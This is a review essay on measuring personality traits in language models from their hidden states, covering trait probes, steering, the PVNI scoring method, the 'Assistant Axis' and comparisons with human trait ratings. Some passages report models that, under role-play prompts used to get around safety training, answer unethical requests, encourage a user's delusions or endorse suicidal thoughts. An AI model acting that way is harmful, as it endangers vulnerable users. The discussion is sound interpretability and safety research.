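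The researchers noticed little change in open-ended answers, although they only inspected examples. They suggest that the situation may override the steering. The unsteered answers of a smaller Llama model make this plausible. With parts of Tony Soprano's description in the prompt, the model answered the question about primary colours rudely but politely offered an unhappy customer a refund.

The probe directions may also be part of the problem, because a probe's weights can include components that improve its predictions only by cancelling irrelevant variation. Adding those components to a hidden state won't necessarily change what the model writes. *The Steerable Self* compares several ways of steering Big Five traits in small Llama models. Steering with probe directions was unreliable, while activation addition raised a judge's trait ratings by about 25% at the best layer.

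### Labels from a questionnaire

Psychologists have already labelled each questionnaire item with the trait it measures. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) put each of the 60 items of the Big Five Inventory-2 into a prompt that asked the model to name the item's trait. They trained linear probes to predict the trait from the hidden state of the last token, and tested each item with a probe trained on the other 59.

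In all the models they tested, which had 2 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose steeply in the first fifth of the layers and stayed high until the last. Smaller models did about as well as larger ones from the same family.

These labels don't record trait levels. "Is talkative" and "tends to be quiet" both count as extraversion items, so the probe can detect that a sentence is about sociability, but not whether the person described is sociable. The probe is therefore evidence only that the model represents the concept of the trait, and Harada and Hamada describe their aim in the same way.

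Shared wording may explain some of the accuracy. The inventory divides its 60 items among 15 narrower facets, such as sociability. When researchers hold out one item, an average of three closely related items from the same facet stay in the training set. Holding out whole facets would be a harder test. The rise in accuracy in the early layers is also what one would expect if the probes relied partly on individual words, which were easier to recover from ELMo's first layer than from its second.

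Harada and Hamada then looked for "concept neurons", single units inside a layer that respond more strongly to items about one trait than to other items. In Llama 3 8B, these were most common around layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, and different traits had mostly different neurons. To test their role, the researchers changed the neurons' activity while the model processed an item. For an extraversion item, they might raise the agreeableness neurons to nearly their highest observed values and lower the extraversion neurons to nearly their lowest.

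At layer 16, this changed the probe's reading to the intended trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits, and rarely to any other trait. Most of the effect came from raising the target neurons. Lowering the original trait's neurons alone mostly changed the readings to various unintended traits.

The model's own answers were harder to change. When the researchers altered neurons throughout the model, its answer changed to the intended trait in at most about half of cases, and often changed to extraversion instead. When they altered only layer 16, where the probe had responded strongly, the model almost never gave the intended answer.

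Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the intervention acts directly on the layer the probe reads, while the answer also depends on the later layers. But the gap shows that researchers can move a probe's reading a long way without changing the output. The output here was also only the name of a trait, and nobody tested whether raising a model's agreeableness neurons would make it treat users more kindly.

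### Labels from public records

Political scientists use the votes of members of the US Congress to score them from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). These scores, called DW-NOMINATE, don't depend on any language model. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three chat models, including Llama 2 7B, to write a statement as each of 552 politicians who served between 2019 and 2021. They trained ridge probes to predict the politicians' scores from the activations of attention heads, the components of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. Each of Llama 2 7B's 1,024 heads had its own probe.

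The researchers trained the probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The best head in each model reached a rank correlation of about .85 with the true scores, and averaging the 32 best heads raised this to between .86 and .89. Small neural networks did no better than linear probes. With shuffled scores, the correlation was about .15, which is roughly what the best of a thousand probes would reach by chance.

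Shuffling the scores among all 552 politicians doesn't rule out the possibility that the probes detect only party. The two parties had similar numbers of members and their scores barely overlap, so a probe that recovered only a politician's party would reach a rank correlation of about .87 (√3/2 for two equal groups). To test whether the probes detect degrees of conservatism, researchers could shuffle the scores within each party or check how well the probes rank politicians of the same party.

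Kim and colleagues were more concerned that the models had memorised the scores, since the prompts contained little besides a name. So they applied the same probes, without retraining, to statements attributed to 400 news outlets. The predictions had rank correlations of .72 to .80 with human analysts' ratings of the outlets' political slant. This makes memorised voting scores an unlikely explanation, but the models could have learned an outlet's reputation from training text as easily as a senator's.

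Essays without names are a better test. As a model wrote a balanced essay about immigration, the probe gave liberal readings for the benefits that supporters see and conservative readings for the problems that opponents see. The researchers show examples of this and leave a systematic evaluation to later work. If the pattern holds up, the probe detects the viewpoint expressed in each passage.

Kim and colleagues then used the probes' weights to steer the models as the models wrote 1,134 statements on nine political issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people on a sample. Steering strength correlated with slant at .61 in Llama and at about .4 in the other two models. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, perhaps because opinions differ more widely on these issues than on others, such as trust in science. So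 these directions, unlike those of Frising and Balcells, clearly affect open-ended writing.

The unsteered statements are better evidence of the models' default political leanings, and GPT-4o rated the statements from all three models as leaning liberal. However, the probes' readings of Mistral 7B's text weakly suggested a conservative lean. The probes learned their scale from politicians' names, so a reading of zero may not correspond to a politically centrist essay.

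### Labels from the model's own choices

Labels that record the model's own choices come closest to measuring a disposition. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing option A would count as indifference, not preference.

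They summarised the choices by giving each outcome a utility, a number that says how strongly the model favours it. Since models do not always choose consistently, each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

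Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's hidden states while it processed that outcome alone. The predicted utilities matched held-out choices more often in larger models, where they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The researchers conclude that larger models represent utilities internally.

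But a model might choose the fall in poverty because its training text treats poverty as bad, and the probe might detect how desirable people generally find an outcome. Either this or real values could equally explain why larger models' utilities resemble one another. The choices are also hypothetical, so they resemble answers to a questionnaire. In a partial check, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

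*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic choices. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and let the model choose which to complete. They trained ridge probes on the utilities of 4,000 tasks and tested them on 1,000 others. The predictions correlated with the true utilities at .87 for Gemma and .94 for Qwen. When the researchers held out whole topics, the correlations fell slightly, to .83 for Gemma and .87 for Qwen.

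To check whether a task's content was enough to predict its utility, they trained the same kind of probe on vectors from a separate embedding model. It did worse than the probes on the chat models' own hidden states. With no role in the prompt, the probe on Gemma's hidden states scored harmless tasks 4.5 points above harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the same probe scored harmful tasks 1.2 points above harmless ones. The probe on the embedding model scored harmless tasks higher in both cases, although the embedding model had processed the same conversations.

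Steering experiments suggest that the model uses this direction when it chooses. When the researchers added the direction to one task's tokens in Gemma and subtracted it from the other's, the probability of choosing the first task rose to about 99%. When they reversed the signs, it fell to about 1%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

This is the best evidence among these studies that a probe can detect a disposition, in this case the default assistant's tendency to choose some tasks over others. But the direction may represent something broader than preference, because it also separated true statements from false ones. The probe's readings also depend on which character the model is playing. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −.15 with the assistant's, yet the probe trained on the assistant's choices predicted the evil character's preferences from Gemma's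 hidden states in that role, with a correlation of .24. A high score for a harmful task could therefore reflect the preferences of a character that a user requested.

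## Placing the model itself on a trait axis

To measure how cruel a model is, researchers need a zero and a unit as well as a direction for cruelty. The Celsius scale gets both from the freezing and boiling points of water. A trait direction has no such fixed points, so researchers have to choose them. They also have to decide which of the model's hidden states to score, because these differ when the model plays a tutor, plays a villain or has no instructions.

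Even within one model, raw scores on different traits aren't in comparable units. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), researchers tried to predict a chatbot's traits from its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. They projected the prompt's hidden states onto several trait directions and adjusted for the length of each direction. The traits' scores still had very different scales, so the researchers rescaled them. A raw projection of 4 on kindness and 2 on curiosity therefore doesn't mean a model is twice as kind as it is curious.

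### Interpolating between two judged anchors

Ma, Zhang and Weng propose a complete scoring procedure in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, which appeared as a preprint in January 2026 and in a revised conference version in July. They call it Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), and they apply it to each of the Big Five separately:

1. The model answers a set of open questions under three instructions. One asks for a high level of the trait, one for a low level, and one is neutral.
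2. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the high and low answers from 0 to 100. The two averages, s_pos and s_neg, serve as anchors. The judge does not score the neutral answers.
3. The researchers average the model's hidden states over the answers to each instruction, which gives three vectors, h_pos, h_neg and h_neu.
4. They subtract h_neg from the other two. The first result, v_p = h_pos − h_neg, is the usual difference in means. The second, v_n = h_neu − h_neg, leads from the low answers to the neutral ones.
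5. They calculate how far along v_p the neutral answers lie, as a fraction of its length:

c = ⟨v_n, v_p⟩ / ⟨v_p, v_p⟩

6. They convert this fraction into a score between the anchors:

score = s_neg + c (s_pos − s_neg)

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. If c falls below 0 or above 1, the researchers set it to 0 or 1.

In the invented example used earlier for the difference in means, the three numbers in a hidden state varied with topic, cruelty and curtness. The cruel answers had an average of (4, 5, 4) and the kind ones (4, 1, 1). Suppose the neutral answers average (3, 3, 0), and the judge gives the cruel answers 90 and the kind ones 10. Then

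v_p = (4, 5, 4) − (4, 1, 1) = (0, 4, 3)

v_n = (3, 3, 0) − (4, 1, 1) = (−1, 2, −1)

c = (0 + 8 − 3) / (0 + 16 + 9) = 5 / 25 = 0.2

score = 10 + 0.2 × (90 − 10) = 26

Any flaw in the direction also affects PVNI. The neutral answers lie exactly halfway between kind and cruel on the second number, which measures cruelty, so the score would be 50 if the direction captured cruelty alone. The score is only 26 because the direction mixes cruelty with curtness, and the neutral answers are less curt than the kind ones.

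### What low spread shows

Ma and colleagues tested PVNI on three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with two Big Five questionnaires of 50 and 120 items (IPIP-BFFM-50 and IPIP-NEO-120) and with a method in which the judge scores a model's open-ended answers directly. They repeated every measurement with ten sets of prompts that varied the questions and ten that varied the instructions.

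PVNI had the smallest standard deviation for every trait and model in both conditions. These are the results for two traits when the questions varied:

| Model | Extraversion, judged answers | Extraversion, PVNI | Neuroticism, judged answers | Neuroticism, PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.82 ± 15.31 | 42.89 ± 2.49 | 28.79 ± 2.88 | 36.45 ± 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.28 ± 4.43 | 51.02 ± 1.27 | 12.06 ± 3.10 | 32.07 ± 1.13 |
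| Mistral 7B | 36.98 ± 24.86 | 60.15 ± 5.89 | 15.23 ± 4.96 | 35.16 ± 1.35 |

The comparison with questionnaires didn't favour PVNI, because the researchers only reworded the questionnaire items, while for PVNI and the judged answers they replaced the questions with different ones about the same trait. But when they varied the instructions for PVNI, they rewrote only the high and low ones, so the reported spread leaves out any uncertainty about what counts as a neutral instruction.

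Some of the stability is built into the method, because the score has to fall between the two anchors. Qwen's answers scored 98.5 for agreeableness when it was told to act as an agreeable character, and still scored 80.5 when it was told to act as a disagreeable one. Its final score therefore had to fall within that 18-point range whatever its hidden states were, while a questionnaire score can fall anywhere on the scale.

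A fairer test compares the spread within each model with the differences between models, since a method that scored every model 50 would be perfectly stable but couldn't tell them apart. On neuroticism, the three models lie within 4.4 points of one another by PVNI and within 16.7 by judged answers. Dividing the standard deviation of the models' scores by the typical spread within a model gives 2.0 for PVNI and 2.4 for judged answers, so PVNI is no better at telling the models apart on this trait. It does better on the other four traits. On extraversion, for example, the ratio is 2.3 for PVNI and 0.7 for judged answers. The gain in precision is probably real for most traits, though three models is a very small sample.

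Precise scores can still be wrong. On extraversion, the two methods rank the models in opposite orders. For Llama's neuroticism, PVNI gives 32.07 ± 1.13, judged answers give 12.06 ± 3.10, IPIP-NEO-120 gives 30.6 ± 8.92 and IPIP-BFFM-50 gives 42.5 ± 10.40. These figures are the same in the preprint and the July version. The study's design provides no way to tell which is right. PVNI's score is close to that of the longer questionnaire, IPIP-NEO-120, but questionnaires have the problems that internal measures were supposed to avoid.

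The 20-point gap between PVNI and the judged answers is a particular problem because both use the same judge and scale. PVNI assumes that the judge's score rises in proportion to the distance along the direction. If mild cruelty barely raised the judge's score, the neutral answers in the example might get a 12, but PVNI would still give 26. Ma and colleagues defend the assumption with a theoretical analysis, but that analysis assumes that scores change almost linearly when hidden states move a short way. The error can grow with the square of the distance, and it could be large here because the two anchors are far apart by design.

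The researchers also report that PVNI agrees with the other methods. Across the five traits, a model's PVNI scores correlated with its scores from judged answers at .95 for Qwen and .99 for Llama, and with its average scores on the two questionnaires at .88 and .92. But this agreement may depend little on the hidden states. The published anchors for Qwen imply that c was between 0.45 and 0.54 for every trait except agreeableness (0.72). Taking the midpoint between the anchors for each trait, without using the hidden states, gives a profile that also correlates with Qwen's judged answers at .95. The agreement arises mostly because the judge rates Qwen's answers as open, conscientious and agreeable even when the instruction asks for the opposite.

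A test in two languages is better evidence for the method. When the instructions were in Chinese instead of English, Qwen's lower anchor for agreeableness rose from 80.5 to 85.6, while c fell from 0.72 to 0.61. The final score barely changed (93.40 in English and 93.16 in Chinese), and scores for the other four traits also stayed within 0.4 points. We would expect this if the neutral state has a fixed position and only the anchors move. However, the test covers only one model, and a stable position could still have the wrong label.

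### From "intrinsic dispositions" to "behavioral bias"

The researchers changed their description of what PVNI measures between the two versions of the paper. In the January preprint, they object that questionnaires confuse performed personas with "intrinsic dispositions". In the July version, they replace this phrase with "protocol-conditioned behavioral bias", meaning a stable tendency under a given task, way of asking and scoring rule. They add that PVNI "does not establish personality as an entity" and is not evidence that models have humanlike personalities.

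The new wording fits the experiments better, since a disposition has to appear across situations and the researchers mostly asked single questions without follow-up. But it is still a claim about behaviour, and they did not test whether PVNI scores predict how a model behaves outside the measurement.

Ma and colleagues also concede that the judge may be biased, but reply that it only sets the anchors and that they mainly claim lower variance, not correct absolute scores. This defence is reasonable, but it means they can't also claim that a neuroticism score of 32 means something by itself. They answer the objection that PVNI needs access to hidden states by saying that it is a research tool, and they suggest looking for substitutes based on output probabilities. They also want tests on more traits, languages and kinds of model, and in long conversations.

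The preprint lists further limits that the July version leaves out. One is that the neutral state may not lie on the line between the low and high answers. In the invented example, the neutral answers are about 2.4 units from the kind ones, but only 1 unit of that is along the direction, and PVNI doesn't measure the rest. The researchers had replied that limiting c to between 0 and 1 and averaging over prompts would help, but admitted that neither guarantees a well-calibrated score.

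Another limit of the preprint is that its trait directions overlap. The July version partly addresses this by reporting that neuroticism directions from differently worded prompts had an average cosine similarity of .87, compared with .47 between neuroticism and cautiousness. The separation was weaker for extraversion, with .79 between different wordings and .58 with assertiveness. Some of that overlap is expected, because psychologists usually count assertiveness as part of extraversion. But the .79 means that rewording the prompts turned the extraversion direction by almost 40 degrees on average.

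### The default assistant among other characters

Lu and colleagues avoid judged anchors by comparing the default assistant with the 275 roles they had models play. They averaged hidden states separately over answers in which the model fully played the role and answers in which it still called itself an AI, so each role gave up to two vectors. This produced 377 to 463 vectors for each of their three models.

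Between 4 and 19 principal components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation among these vectors. In ordinary chats, these components explained 19 to 34% of the variation in hidden states. The researchers think much of the rest concerns content and grammar.

The first component runs from fantastical characters to roles such as consultant. On a scale where the most extreme characters are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from the consultant end. On the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end. The researchers left the default assistant out when they calculated the components, so the method did not force it to the edge.

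To measure how far a model departs from its default, they defined the "Assistant Axis" as

a = average hidden state of the default assistant − average vector of all fully played roles

This axis and the first component had a cosine similarity above .71 at the middle layer of every model. The researchers recommend the subtraction for future work because the two may not coincide. In Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from the same family as one they studied, the default assistant did not lie at either end of the first component. The preprint's abstract calls the axis the "leading component" of the space of characters, while the conference version's abstract says only that such an axis exists.

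The Assistant Axis has a sensible reference point, but it can't show which traits the default assistant has. The assistant scores high by definition, so it would score high even if it were cruel. A low score shows that the model has moved away from its default, but not which traits it has taken on. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, although the model gave more harmful answers after playing a demon.

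They also compared the default assistant's average hidden state with their vectors for 240 traits. The most similar traits included calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and meticulous for Qwen, and patient and diplomatic for Llama. But these rankings only compare traits within a model, so patience may rank higher in Llama than in Gemma even if Gemma is more patient.

When the base version of Gemma processed answers written by the chat version, its vector for each role had a cosine similarity above .99 with the chat version's vector. A character's position on the axis therefore depends almost entirely on the text rather than on whether the model processing it has been trained as an assistant. The axis measures the character that the text expresses, so the chat model's own disposition is the character it tends to express when nobody asks for one.

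Steering suggests that the axis also helps determine how a model presents itself. Lu and colleagues asked models to play professional roles close to the assistant on the axis, then asked who they were. In the role of a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and said it was a language model. When the researchers moved its hidden states away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering often made the models speak in a mystical, theatrical style.

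### How conversations move the default

A neutral score is most useful if the model stays near its neutral state in ordinary use. To test this, Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users with different backgrounds. The models under study received no special instructions and held conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI, with 100 conversations on each subject.

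In coding conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant end. They moved much further from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users. Llama moved most in discussions about AI, while Gemma also moved somewhat in writing tasks, perhaps because users asked for a particular author's voice.

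The researchers call this movement "persona drift", but the model's position seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on its own earlier position. When they used embeddings of about 15,000 user messages to predict the model's position in its next answer, the latest message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variation. It explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The researchers note that each message also depends on the conversation before it, so gradual changes in the user's messages may still move the model gradually.

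A conversation can also move a model back toward the assistant end of the axis. In one, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its hidden states began far from that end. Requests for ordinary explanations gradually brought them back. When the user then asked for help getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

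Some of the measured movement may come from the subject and not from any change in character. Answers about grief contain different words from answers about software, and an axis that separates consultants from poets would probably respond to the difference even if the assistant behaved impeccably. Lu and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation comes from "activation capping", an intervention that stops hidden states from falling below a chosen level on the axis:

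h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is a hidden state, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, h stays the same. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in a large collection of role-played and default answers, which was close to the default assistant's average projection.

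Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama in this way reduced harmful responses by almost 60% on prompts that use a role to get around safety training, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. In reruns of conversations that had gone badly, Qwen stopped encouraging a user's delusions, and Llama recognised signs of suicidal thoughts where it had previously endorsed them. Capping along an axis that tracked only the subject of the conversation would be unlikely to have these effects.

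Models that stay stable in short coding conversations may still drift in longer ones. *ContextEcho* (2026) looks for drift in the behaviour of 23 models from ten organisations, using coding sessions in which an AI agent takes thousands of steps. Many models drifted from their usual character, mainly in their tone and how they presented themselves. Some changed almost immediately, and one barely changed. These findings are compatible with the earlier finding of stability, because 15 turns with a simulated user are a very different test from a session of 9,643 steps.

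A neutral instruction and a list of questions capture only part of the default assistant's behaviour. A model might score 26 for cruelty on questions about office life and 45 after an hour with an abusive user. Reporting only the first score leaves out the situations in which a disposition to cruelty would matter most. Researchers could instead sample many kinds of conversation and report the distribution of scores.

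### Comparing scores between models

Comparing different models is harder still, because each model has its own hidden states. A direction from Gemma has no meaning in Llama, and even the number of dimensions can differ between models. Researchers have to extract a new direction from each model, and a projection of 5 may be large in one model but small in another.

PVNI reports every score on the judge's scale from 0 to 100. Whether this solves the problem depends on the anchors, since some models are bad at portraying a trait. Suppose two models behave identically by default, and their neutral answers lie 1 unit from their kind ones. Model A's cruel answers lie 5 units from its kind ones, but model B portrays cruelty weakly, so its cruel answers lie only 2.5 units away. The judge gives both models' kind answers a score of 10.

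| | Judge's score rises in proportion to distance | Judge barely notices mild cruelty |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score for A's cruel answers | 90 | 90 |
| Judge's score for B's cruel answers | 50 | 20 |
| PVNI score for A | 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 26 | 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 26 |
| PVNI score for B | 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 26 | 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 14 |
| Judge's score for the neutral answers | 26 | 12 |

In the first case, B's poor acting makes no difference, because the lower anchor and the larger fraction cancel out. In the second, A looks almost twice as cruel as B although they behave identically. Models often differ in how well they act. Researchers had trouble making Qwen act out self-interest, for example. The comparison therefore depends on whether the judge's scores are proportional.

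The default assistant's position among other characters has a similar weakness. If Lu and colleagues had added one character far beyond all the others, the default assistant's position on their scale from 0 to 1 would have changed even though the model had not.

The results show that some dimensions are similar across models. The roles' positions on the first component correlated above .92 for every pair of models. On the second component, the correlation was .89 between Qwen and Llama but below .61 between Gemma and either of them. On the third, Gemma's arrangement of the roles had almost nothing in common with theirs. Comparing the models' defaults therefore makes sense on the first component but may not be meaningful on the third. Even a correlation of 1 would not establish a common zero or unit, because doubling all of one model's values or adding 10 to them leaves the correlation unchanged.

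Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. In a simple version, a person's answer x depends on the trait level θ as

x = τ + λθ + ε

where τ is now the starting level of the scale, λ is its unit and ε is noise. If two groups share λ but not τ, researchers can compare differences within each group but not the groups' levels. Celsius and Kelvin thermometers are related in this way. A rise of 5 degrees means the same on both, but 20 on one and 293 on the other describe the same room. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, treats invariance as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between humans and language models. The same reasoning applies to comparisons between two language models, and neither Ma and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tested for it.

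Full invariance may be too strict a requirement. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, notes that researchers who compare human cultures disagree about whether they need it, and that a widely used index of human values does not have it across countries. But those researchers at least give everyone the same questions, whereas with internal measures each model has its own direction and usually its own set of answers.

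Researchers could get closer to a common scale by having every model process the same reference texts, whose cruelty people have already rated. For each model, they would then find the numbers α and β that best convert projections into human ratings:

rating ≈ α + β × projection

A model whose projections are all large would get a small β, and one whose projections are all shifted upwards would get a lower α. Researchers could then convert the projections of each model's ordinary answers and compare the results. They would have to check that the conversion also works for texts the models wrote themselves. The conversion would provide a common scale only for the cruelty that answers express.

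Comparing readings within one model doesn't require a known zero point. If the same direction gives a higher cruelty reading late in a conversation than at the start, researchers can say that the reading rose without knowing how cruel the model was to begin with, because the choice of zero shifts both readings equally. They still have to rule out that a change of subject caused the rise.

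## Comparing the model's map of traits with the human one

A projection onto a cruelty direction has no natural zero or unit, so researchers can't compare it directly with a human rating of cruelty, but they can compare how traits relate to one another. People who consider someone cruel usually consider that person vengeful too, and seldom generous. If a model's directions for these traits are related in the same way, the directions are probably labelled correctly, and the model organises these trait concepts much as people do.

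### The Mantel correlation

The comparison needs two similarity matrices, which are tables with one row and one column for each trait. In the human matrix, an entry records how strongly two traits go together in people's ratings. In the model's matrix, it records the similarity between the directions for those traits. The Mantel correlation is the ordinary correlation between the matching entries, counting each pair of traits once. Here is an invented example with three traits:

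| Pair of traits | Human matrix | Model's matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel and vengeful | .8 | .5 |
| Cruel and curt | .3 | .6 |
| Vengeful and curt | .1 | .1 |

Both columns have an average of .4. Multiplying the matching deviations from that average and adding up the products gives .4 × .1 + (−.1) × .2 + (−.3) × (−.3) = .11. The squared deviations add up to .26 in the human column and .14 in the model's, so

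r = .11 / √(.26 × .14) ≈ .58

The match is only moderate because the model links cruelty too closely with curtness, which would happen if its cruel answers happened to be curt. The Mantel correlation, r, measures the pattern of the relations between traits and not their strength, so halving every number in the model's column would leave it unchanged.

The usual significance test for a correlation doesn't work here, because the pairs are not independent. A badly extracted cruelty direction spoils two of the three pairs in the example, and it would spoil 384 pairs in a study of 385 traits. In a test that the biostatistician Nathan Mantel proposed in 1967, researchers instead shuffle the trait labels of one matrix, moving its rows and columns together, and count how often the correlation is at least as high as the original. Three traits have six possible orders, and two of them give a correlation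 of .58 or more, so the p-value is 1/3. Even a perfect match would give a p-value of 1/6.

### Millions of ratings of fictional characters

Geng and colleagues took their human matrix from a website where volunteers rate fictional characters on scales between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. The data contain 77 million ratings from 3.4 million raters. The researchers dropped scales about things like age, height or occupation, and scales with too few characters near either end. On each of the remaining 414 scales, they averaged the ratings for each of 2,000 characters, and then they correlated the scales across characters. When they split the raters into random halves, the two matrices correlated at .998, so the human map is highly reproducible.

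For the model's matrix, the researchers needed one direction per scale from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. They told the model to be a character with a certain trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning", and asked what it would do in ten situations. For each end of a scale, they used the five characters whom people had rated as most extreme. A judge model then discarded answers that didn't clearly show the trait. Four people checked a sample of 100 answers. Among those the judge had kept, their majority view matched the intended end of the scale for 79% and the opposite end for 6%, and the rest were ambiguous. The researchers then subtracted average hidden states at layer 20 in the usual way and obtained usable directions for 385 scales.

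The two matrices had a Mantel correlation of .77 over 73,920 pairs of scales. In 10,000 shuffles, the correlations stayed close to zero, with a standard deviation of .004. Some of the match could come from near-synonyms, which any competent language model would place together. The researchers therefore grouped scales that people used almost interchangeably and removed every pair within a group, which lowered the correlation only to .71.

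The choice of characters is a more serious concern, because it came from the same ratings as the human matrix. Suppose one villain is among the five most extreme characters for both cruelty and vengefulness. His manner of speaking then enters both directions and makes them more similar, because people rated him high on both traits. Geng and colleagues tested how much the names matter on 220 scales for which the model could produce enough answers both with and without them. The correlation was .78 with names and trait words, and .64 with trait words alone. The .64 is the cleaner figure because it doesn't depend on characters chosen from the human ratings. That dependence may not explain the whole difference, though, since the names also made the model play its parts more convincingly. Without them, it gave too few usable answers for the harmful end of 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales.

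The model's map matched the human one best for scales with obvious consequences for behaviour, such as empath–psychopath. That scale's similarities to the other scales in the model correlated at .92 with its similarities to them in people's ratings. The match was poor for scales such as Coke–Pepsi (.10) and activist–nonpartisan (−.14), on which raters placed most characters near the middle or relied on vague stereotypes.

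Two main axes explained 59% of the variation among the 385 directions. The larger one separates traits such as knowledgeable, precise and diligent from ignorant, vague and lazy. The smaller one separates warm, friendly and forgiving from cold, unfriendly and vengeful. They resemble two axes that psychologists found in people's judgments of trait words in 1968 and now usually call competence and warmth. This resemblance is an interpretation, because the researchers identified the model's axes from the traits with the most weight on them and didn't measure a correlation with the human axes. Vocabulary and precision also have weight on the competence axis, so it may partly reflect the style of the answers. But the match with people doesn't depend on this axis alone, since the Mantel correlation was .61 without it.

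These results are good evidence that Qwen's trait concepts are organised, but they don't show that the organisation reflects more than the meanings of trait words. SQuID, which uses only embedded questionnaire items, reproduced survey correlations between human values about as well (.74).

### Reading characters from their dialogue

Geng and colleagues then tested the directions on text that the model hadn't written. They collected at least 300 words of dialogue from each of 256 characters whom they had not used to build the directions. They ran each character's lines through Qwen, averaged the hidden states and correlated the result with all 385 directions. This gave them a profile of each character, which they compared with human ratings.

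The correlation between the two profiles was positive for 95% of the characters, with a median of .33. The median rose to .40 on the 195 scales whose relations to other scales best matched the human ones. Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* had one of the highest correlations, at .77. The quotations contain almost no trait words, so the directions must respond to something subtler than those words.

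It is less clear how well the profiles tell characters apart, because the shuffle test for this result reassigned traits, not characters. If people rate most fictional characters as more dramatic than dull, a single dramatic profile would agree with nearly all the characters' ratings. A stricter test would check whether the profile from Corleone's lines matches his own ratings better than it matches Aladdin's.

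About 7% of the characters had negative correlations on the 195 better scales, which the researchers attribute to the reading depending on how a character talks. Little John, Robin Hood's companion, speaks bluntly, and his lines read as cold and self-interested although people rate him as warm (−.51). Aladdin's clever talk reads as studious, but people see him as a goof-off (−.26). Denny Crane, a declining and absent-minded lawyer in *Boston Legal*, speaks so confidently that he reads as focused and precise (−.29).

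The model's profiles may still be accurate for the dialogue it was given. The raters knew the whole story, including what the characters did, while the model had only a selection of their lines. People who had never heard of Little John might also find him cold if they read the same quotations. Comparing the model with such readers would show whether the mismatch comes from the directions or from the quotations themselves. In either case, a profile of this kind describes expressed traits rather than dispositions.

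### The same comparison with questionnaire answers

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, built their human matrix from 272 Taiwanese university students' answers about themselves on seven questionnaires in Traditional Chinese. The questionnaires have 114 items, divided into 16 subscales, and cover empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five, independence from others, life satisfaction and loneliness. They compared the students' correlations with those from 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were instruction-tuned, meaning they had further training to follow instructions.

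To extract a direction for loneliness, for example, the researchers gave the model invented answers to all 114 items. The answers to the loneliness items were either all at the maximum or all at the minimum, and the rest were random. The model then answered 20 open questions in character, such as how it spends a weekend. The researchers repeated this with ten random sets of answers to the other items, then subtracted the average hidden state for the low-loneliness characters from the average for the high-loneliness ones.

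| Model | Mantel correlation, base | Mantel correlation, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −.06 | .37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | at most .14 | .42 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | .13 | .66 |

Models with up to 3 billion parameters had correlations near zero in both versions. The researchers picked each model's layer after seeing which matched best, and this inflates the results. With the layer nearest 60% of each model's depth instead, the correlation fell from .66 to .51 for the larger Qwen model and from .42 to .29 for the smaller one, and stayed the same for Llama. Similar wording of the questionnaire items doesn't explain the match, since adjusting for it changed no model's correlation by more than .03.

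The low values for base models are harder to interpret. Geng and colleagues suggest that the human structure of traits is latent in language. If so, a model should acquire it before anyone trains it as an assistant. The low values seem to contradict this, but they may only show that base models are bad at this task. A base model often doesn't stay in the role that a prompt describes, and then its "high" and "low" answers hardly differ. The directions were also unreliable in the smaller models. Researchers could test this by having base models continue stories about a third person, a method that has produced working trait directions in other base models.

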